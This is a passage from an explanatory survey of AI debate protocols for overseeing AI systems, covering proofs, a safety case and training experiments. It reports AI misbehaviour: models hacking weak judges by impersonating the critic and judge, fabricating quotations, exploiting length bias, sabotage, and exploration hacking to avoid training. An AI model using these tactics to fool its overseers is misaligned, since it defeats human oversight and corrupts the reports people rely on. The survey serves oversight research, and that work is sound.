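Without such a remedy, debate can still deal with arguments in which a random search would find an error. These include short arguments and long ones that fail only if they contain many errors. If a single error invalidates an argument with 1,024 steps, a judge has to check 1,014 of them to have a 99% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 44 random checks are enough for a 99% chance of finding an error.

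Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short nor robust in this sense. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that would let a layperson reach the same confidence. An AI system that has learned its own concepts and shortcuts from data may be in the same position. Debate might still help people verify arguments that are too long for them to follow alone, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system.

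## Debate rules redesigned so that the honest side can afford to win

In the original debate design, an honest debater may have to find a false step that no available computer could find. Between 2023 and 2026, theorists proposed three new sets of rules that limit how much work the honest debater must do. In all three, Alice defends an answer and Bob challenges it, and either may be the dishonest one.

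The proofs treat the human judge as a black box, so anyone can get the judge's answer to a question, but nobody can inspect how the judge reached it. They also assume that the debaters have learned to predict those answers.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a careful person could check the whole argument in T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must answer does not grow with T.

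These rules prevent obfuscated arguments because the liar can't end with a claim that is hard to check. In the RSA-2048 example, Alice could no longer just say that a range of numbers contains no factor. She would have to show a division for every number in the range, and there are far too many to write down. Bob could check each line she did write.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice's instructions tell her to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so she has to predict what share of human raters would see one. Suppose she leaves out a study and predicts three quarters. If Bob disputes this, raters need to check only that study, not the rest of the review, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

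Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The proof therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, though, the protocol tests whether Alice's disputed estimate is off by 1/600, which takes about 20 million human answers by the paper's formula. Proofs like this rarely aim for the smallest possible number, so a practical version might need far fewer.

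The main restriction is that Alice must have a complete written argument that a person could check. For a large program, she would have to explain how and why every piece works. This excludes the intuitive expert judgements that worried Barnes and Christiano.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, lets the debaters follow one branch of an argument without writing out the others. It also frees Bob from having to find the error.

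Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that sub-claim, and Bob estimates how likely each new piece is to be true. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the sub-claim, Alice gains if the change is in the direction she predicted and loses if it isn't. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so Bob can't profit by starting with a false estimate and correcting it later.

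Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and neither side knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, but still implies that the whole claim is false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, his next estimate is off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a trick that used to beat Bob.

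A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim with 100 parts by saying that exactly one part is false. Each of his estimates is then wrong by only one percentage point, but he has denied the whole claim. Honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 100-part claim, ρ is 100.

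With d rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and whose splits are all ρ-stable earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. If Alice answers only a share p of the questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small η. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest reward is 1/4,096, and being wrong on a tenth of the questions lowers Alice's average reward by only about 1/41,000. For training to pick up such a small difference, η must be smaller still, and the bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η². That bound also grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

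The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to find him in practice, because it builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which wouldn't be available. The protection against lies also holds only on average, so Alice may still win with false answers to some questions. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined the paper as authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

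In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI agents to play the prover-estimator game and found that they did not settle on honest play. They either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or ended up in uninformative exchanges. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a good Bob exists, but it suggests that ordinary training may not produce one. The study appeared a month before the corrected version of the protocol.

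### Checking how fragile an argument is

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability requirement but give Bob a much easier job. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims. For example, a claim might count as true if all its sub-claims are true, or if most of them are. They also agree on a limit, ρ, for how sensitive a split may be to errors. Each round then has three steps:

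1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If her answers don't combine to give the answer she has already given for the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could change the result. If the split is more sensitive than the limit allows, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

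After d rounds, the judge answers whatever claim is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of answers must have a total weight of at least 1 if reversing them together would change the result. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all the sub-claims, that meets this condition. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its share of that total.

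Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correcting all her false answers to the sub-claims would change the result, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are false.

For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 600 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 400 do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support it, so at least 100 of her 400 answers are false. If each of the 400 papers has a weight of 1/100, any 100 of them weigh 1 and all 400 weigh 4, so ρ is 4. Checking one of the 400 papers at random therefore catches her with a probability of at least 1/4. This probability depends on the proportion of papers she says support the claim, so a literature ten times as large would need no more checking.

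If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false answer is enough to change the result. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The sensitivity falls quickly as the majority grows:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | False answers needed to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
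| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

When Alice asserts a conjunctive claim with n parts, any false part changes the result, so ρ is n. When she denies such a claim, ρ is only 1. If she is lying, every part she calls false is true, so checking any one of them exposes her.

### How often a lie comes to light

If Alice starts with a false answer and obeys the rules, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of carrying a false answer into the next. After d rounds, the judge therefore catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that minimum is 1 in 1,024.

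One debate is therefore weak evidence that Alice is honest. But an honest Alice with suitable splits never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. About 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching a lie. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking all the final claims would take 99^5 checks, or about 9.5 billion. In each debate, an honest Alice has to answer 99 sub-claims in each of five rounds, or 495 in total.

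This calculation assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge made a random mistake in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700. Having seven judges vote on each final claim would reduce the error rate to about one in three million if they err independently, but it would not help if they shared a bias.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. They imagine a checker that combines the roles of the judge and an honest Bob, sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can talk to Alice without limit. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker looks up m of the judge's answers, its chances of accepting the true version of the claim and some false version differ by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of the time on both versions, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d answers, which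 is 1,004 in the example.

This is because the checker can't look everywhere. However it divides its attention, there is some set of final answers that it is unlikely to examine and that would reverse the conclusion, and the errors could be in that set. The proof assumes that all the final questions are different. It also counts the answers Bob predicts for himself, so it limits the combined work of Bob and the judge, not just the judge's time.

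The bound depends on treating the judge as a black box. Some classical proof systems avoid such limits by using the internal workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would mean reading the "code" behind it.

### Whether the opponent is still necessary

In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, and a simple program could calculate the weights and make the random choice for him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent altogether. They object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

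In one of their protocols, a single AI system runs a computation that relies on many human judgements. It first sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that prevents it from later changing its full list of those judgements. It then proves that its result follows from the list, and the verifier compares a random sample of the list with real human answers. If the correct result would stay the same despite errors in 10% of the judgements, a false result requires errors in more than 10%, so a few dozen random checks will almost certainly find one, as with Barnes and Christiano's robust arguments.

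This approach needs an exact description of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose her splits as the debate proceeds. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that the approach can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

A robust argument may not need an opponent, because random checks can find its errors. An opponent is more useful when an argument is fragile but short enough to write out. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent, Bob, can search the whole text for the one false step so that the judge doesn't have to.

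### Honest play that works against any opponent

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with suitable splits beats every possible Bob. A Bob who follows the rules has the same minimum chance of catching any lying Alice on each question.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker result called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and Bob, the follower, sees it and chooses his best reply. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that holds down her reward, but different strategies may require different replies. Similarly, every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to another move, but no move beats all the others.

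The difference matters because Alice keeps changing during training. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to keep learning new replies, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Under the newer rules, Bob can use the same method throughout. This removes one possible source of training failure, but it doesn't ensure that Alice will learn to find suitable splits.

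### True claims that now lose

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues both reject a fragile long argument, even when nobody can locate an error in it. Soundness therefore no longer depends on finding hidden errors, but completeness holds only for true claims that have a robust argument.

The asymmetry in effort remains, but it now affects completeness instead of soundness. Previously, a liar could easily produce an argument that the honest side could not refute. Now Bob can defeat a true argument just by showing that it is fragile, and Alice has to find a less fragile one, which may not exist.

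Splitting a conjunctive claim into smaller groups doesn't reduce the number of debates needed. Suppose the claim has 1,024 parts. If Alice splits it in two each round, ρ is 2 and she needs 10 rounds, so ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024. If she splits it in four, ρ is 4 and she needs five rounds, so ρ^d is 4^5, which is also 1,024. Either way, it takes about as many debates as there are parts, so debate saves no work.

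Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in a formal language that a computer can check, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Doubly-efficient debate can handle other fragile arguments if Alice can write them out in full. None of the three protocols helps with arguments that are both fragile and too long to write out.

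Adding redundancy might make some fragile arguments robust. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three tests are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who does not work on debate protocols, discusses this problem in the first version of prover-estimator debate. That version used majority votes to make arguments stable, but its designers acknowledged that the protocol could not verify that the pieces of evidence were independent.

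### How much the judge has to read

A human judge has limited time, so how much the judge must read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the bits of the question and the debate that the judge has to read. It proves that for any problem debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

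The method resembles doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a computation consists of s elementary operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about log₂(s) bits to identify the operation Bob chose, then three more bits for its result and two inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each after seeing the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions, so with fewer than log₂(n) reads, some bits of the question would go unread in every possible debate. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is about 20.

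The paper's conclusion gives "around 20" as the number of bits needed for such a question, however complex the problem is. That is too low as a general figure. If the original judge's procedure took n³ operations instead of n, the method would need about 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open what happens when that power is limited, so they don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. They suggest that the main obstacle is how much computation honesty requires, since the judge may need to read very little. Reading a bit in this model is also much simpler than most human judgements, such as whether a study has a serious flaw.

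### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, although it had not yet been published.

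In their example, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In each run of about 12 hours, it does work that would take people one or two weeks and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Their argument that this is safe has four parts: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent keeps doing so after training, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

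The first part could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that Alice had not been avoiding better strategies.

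The second part needs stable arguments and judges without large systematic errors. It also needs debaters to be able to defend the truth step by step, which may not be possible for judgements about which research is promising. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater may again be able to use the same term in different senses in different sub-claims.

Buhl and colleagues hoped that later protocols might not need stability. The lower bound of Li and colleagues makes this look unlikely for debates that split claims into sub-claims and treat the judge as a black box. But Li and colleagues' protocol gives Bob a strategy that works against every Alice, which Buhl and colleagues' sketch lacked.

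In the third part, the developers would keep running debates and retraining the agent while it is in use. This is meant to stop its behaviour from drifting when it is given new kinds of tasks.

The fourth part assumes that sabotage takes several bad actions and that a low error rate makes it unlikely for that many to occur in a single run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent with the same average rate could put ten bad actions into one run in ten and none into the others. A guarantee that holds only on average does not rule this out, so the safety case also needs evidence that errors can't cluster. As a further check, the proposal has a version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and the developers use the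 paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Even if researchers filled all these gaps, the argument would apply only where a few errors can't cause a disaster, because retraining would come too late if a single bad action could cause one.

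## Training an AI critic against an AI problem-solver

The proofs about debate describe what happens once both debaters play well. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces such debaters. Guan and Hou's agents never settled on honest play, which is one reason to doubt that it does.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. If the task has known answers, a program can assign the rewards. Summaries and research plans have no answer key, so developers often use another AI model to judge them. The trained model may then learn to earn rewards without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model wins the judge's verdict by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

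An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions and made the judge's verdicts more accurate. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate leads a model to choose better answers.

### The experiment at Google DeepMind

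In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose. They used competition mathematics problems with known answers, but used the answers only to measure accuracy, not in the debate training.

One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets 1 − r. Training changes the model in both roles but not the judge.

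The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that Bob is used only during training, to make the reward more accurate.

For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose briefly and then fell. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and Alice had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. She assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain,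 there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704. Alice's solution also included invented remarks in which Bob and the judge praised her logic, and the judge accepted it.

Alice was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

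The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer when Bob was present. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if they carry no information. The share of right verdicts would be misleading, because if Alice was right 75% of the time, a judge who approved everything would be too.

| How Alice earned her reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
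|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

The difference of 2.1 percentage points is less certain than it looks because it comes from four runs with Bob and three without, and the statistical analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning might itself delay judge hacking, so Bob may not account for all of the delay.

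The simpler remedies the team tried did worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and Alice still eventually hacked the judge.

### What happened without a word limit

In the first debates, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he soon won on almost all the problems. Since the model could solve nearly two thirds of them when training began, he must have been winning against many correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found that he was exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

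The collapse makes sense because Alice learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A right solution earns 0.6 more than a wrong one on average, so training teaches Alice to be right. If Bob's tactics cut these rates to 2% and 1%, the difference is only 0.01. With eight independent votes, the reward for a right solution varies by about 0.05 by chance, and it takes roughly 150 solutions of each kind to show reliably that right solutions earn more. The envelope-stuffers in Carpenter and colleagues' study faced a similar problem, since their rivals' undercounting reduced what they could gain from extra work.

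Kenton and colleagues then told Bob to keep his critiques within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to his private reasoning or to Alice's solution. All three limits stopped the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used more bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The team reports no results for limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how much longer Bob's critiques could get before training failed again.

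Under these limits, Bob could still make good objections. In one problem, Alice calculated a minimum at a point that no three positive numbers could reach. Bob explained in a few sentences that her equation had only one real solution there instead of the three it needed, and the judge ruled against her.

He also learned to quibble, for example by complaining that a problem did not say whether its numbers were real or complex. This rarely won him a majority of the votes but sometimes won him one or two, which was enough to earn some reward. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he hardly ever did. One set of instructions told him to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both, because his reward, 1 − r, is the same for defeating a right answer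 as for exposing a wrong one.

### Why persuading the judge of the truth is harder

The team also tested whether Bob argued badly because he couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. They stopped training Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned reasonably well when he only had to say whether her answer was right, but improved slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The results suggest that his main difficulty was persuasion, although the two rewards aren't directly comparable.

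Kenton and colleagues conclude that if Alice's reasoning is flawed, learning to convince the judge of the true solution is considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. They suspect that the judge's verdicts either were too noisy to learn from or rarely changed.

The rules of this debate add to the difficulty because the verdict depends only on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if her argument is flawed. A real error in her reasoning therefore doesn't decide the verdict, and the judge may have to solve the whole problem. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, one false step is enough to decide it.

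Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than mathematics because the same trick works on many problems. When the team used the answer key to reward Alice, she did much better on the problems she trained on than on new ones, and the gap widened when she trained on only a fifth of the problems. When she had to convince a judge instead, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same kinds of errors on every problem, while mathematical skills each apply to fewer problems.

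### Giving Alice a reply

In another set of runs, the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob exploited this by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming she had misread the problem. The judge still did better with his critiques than without them, but he easily swayed it.

The judge did better again when Alice could reply to Bob. In one debate, her solution was right, but Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative. Alice explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge ruled in her favour. With this extra round, her accuracy was nearly as high as it was with the normal judge and no reply. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

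Alice became a better debater in some ways, but she also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob of misconduct in her replies. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with her replies than without them.

Alice's answers can also improve when Bob is openly dishonest. The team told both players to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept fabricating arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. But Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as without these instructions, because she learned to ignore them and solve the problems. Early in training, she sometimes revealed that she was trying to mislead the judge, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The players were only following written instructions to mislead, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

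### A critic that won with spurious objections

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using the open model Qwen3 for both debaters and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the critic spoke last. The solver became more accurate, and with this judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions.

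The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It sometimes agreed with the solver at first and then attacked in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge. These results come from a single run of each design.

The solver improved even though the verdicts got worse, which can happen as long as right solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge then rejects most right solutions, but they still earn 0.15 more on average than wrong ones, so training still favors right solutions. Training fails only when the attacks remove most of that difference, as they seem to have done in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

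The second team blamed the rules of the debate, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. Qwen3 could already solve most of the second team's problems, and verdicts on its solutions were also highly accurate from the start. Kenton and colleagues think this led the second team to weaken the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, Alice and Bob both had plenty of room to improve.

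That explanation seems incomplete, because Bob hacked the judge on the harder problems too until the team limited his critiques. He also spoke last and gained only from rejection. Critique length looks like a more important difference. The Qwen3 critic could write up to 768 tokens at a time (somewhat under 600 words), about four times Bob's highest limit. The models, judges and problems also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the limit.

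### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the gap in ability is what matters, a word limit that works now might fail once the debaters improve and the judge doesn't. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared this explanation with the alternative that the judge's own ability matters most.

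Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on primary-school mathematics problems. A frozen judge gave the reward, and there was no critic. In one of the 12 combinations of model and judge that Wang tried, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent and ordinary. One problem asked how many pictures three children had drawn. The model worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it.

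To separate the two explanations, Wang compared a judge about six times the size of its model with a more capable judge about five times the size of its own model. If the size gap determined how long a judge lasted, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But the first model fooled its judge after about 26 training steps, while the second took about 90. Wang counted a judge as fooled when the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. A second comparison gave the same result.

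Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones also tended to be hacked less in the end. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between initial ability and final hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A judge's size was a poor predictor of hacking across different model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all paired with the same small model, ended up 37%, 67% and 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer.

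Twelve combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, as Wang acknowledges. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model could. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning first. The study had no critic, so it doesn't show whether a critic's advantage grows as debaters improve. But it gives developers a reason to test a judge on a sample of right and wrong answers before using it, instead of relying on its size.

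### Whether a word limit is a principled fix

There is a reasonable argument for handicapping Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that he sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt his attack to it, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. They don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's first answers improve. They compare him to a lawyer who has to argue a client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

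A length limit also seems suited to the task, because an honest critic may need only a few words to name one false step, while a critic who wins by volume needs many. But this works only if the judge recognises the error once Bob points to it, and a weak judge may need a long explanation. Kenton and colleagues accept that their limits may prevent Bob from explaining subtle errors clearly. Under contest theory, a penalty on sabotage alone would be better than a word limit, which restricts honest and dishonest criticism alike.

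The limit also stops only one kind of judge hacking. Bob could still use bold type and, with the weakened judge, made-up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Developers also can't choose the limit just by making the contest even. If Alice is right on 75% of the problems, Bob should win 25% of the debates, and if she improves to 90%, he should win only 10%. Without an answer key, developers can notice if Bob is winning almost every debate, but if he wins 25%, they can't tell whether those are the ones he should win. The DeepMind team could check because they had the answers. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key, though that judge could have blind spots of its own.

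A word limit therefore looks more like a setting to tune than a principled fix. The similar results at 50, 100 and 150 words suggest that developers don't have to choose the limit very precisely for one judge and one kind of problem. They will probably have to choose it again when the judge or the task changes. A few sentences may be enough to expose an error in a page of algebra but not in a long piece of research.

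Some related methods adjust the balance during training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to distinguish a model's answers from reference answers, and holds back the judge's training so that the judge doesn't get too strong too quickly and the reward stays useful to the model. However, the method needs reference answers.

Another option is not to reward the critic. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a model challenges its own answers, but training rewards only its answers and its final decisions, so the challenger has no incentive to hack a judge or to improve. Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that didn't learn, and in preliminary runs these did no better than having no critic. However, they cite an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts, in which optimising the critic added little. According to *Debate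 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic that doesn't learn helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says.

A more direct fix is to reward the critic only for objections that are true. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver acts on the advice and the answer improves on that point. This method also needs regular adjustment, since the critic needs further training as the solver improves. Even a few false objections can be harmful. In one *RLVP* (2026) test, a critic caught every violation of a rule but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. It was useless as a training reward, while a simple program that checked the rule worked.

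In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade mathematical proofs and describe their flaws. At first, the grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing the flaw. They trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average score for the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate.

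This method uses an advantage that the builder has, which is that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. It also lets the critic write at length. But the figure of 0.96 comes from the same kind of checker that the grader was trained to satisfy, so it may overstate the improvement. The checker can also have blind spots. Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians to grade proofs and critiques before they could train either model, and such grades would be hard to get for tasks where even experts struggle to tell a good critique from a bad one.

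## Whether judges side with the truthful debater

Training gives a debater many chances to learn what fools a particular judge, as Bob did in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. But debate could also fail before any training if judges are no more likely to believe the truthful side than the other.

### What the truth needs in theory

Kovařík and Carey rate a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In their model, the debaters know every fact and the judge can check one fact per debate. One check is enough to deter lies about single facts, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can penalise it. The debaters can then mislead only by choosing which facts to reveal.

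Suppose 30 facts favour the true answer, each worth one point to the judge, and five facts favour the false answer, each worth three points. All the evidence together favours the truth by 30 points to 15. But if each debater can reveal only five facts, the false answer wins by 15 to 5. The two sides tie at 15 turns each, and the truth wins only in a longer debate. A short debate therefore works better when the truth rests on a few strong facts than when it rests on many weak ones.

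In this model, a debater never does worse by speaking second, because the second speaker can choose each fact after seeing what the first reveals. Suppose the question is how likely something is, and the judge would settle on 40% if the debater arguing for a high figure spoke first and 70% if that debater spoke second. Kovařík and Carey prove that if chance decides the order, any answer from 40% to 70% is a best answer for the debaters. If the correct figure is 90%, the debate can therefore be wrong by up to 50 percentage points.

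Unlike the judge in this model, real judges sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from what they hear, so experiments are needed to find out whether the truthful debater still has an advantage.

### Early experiments

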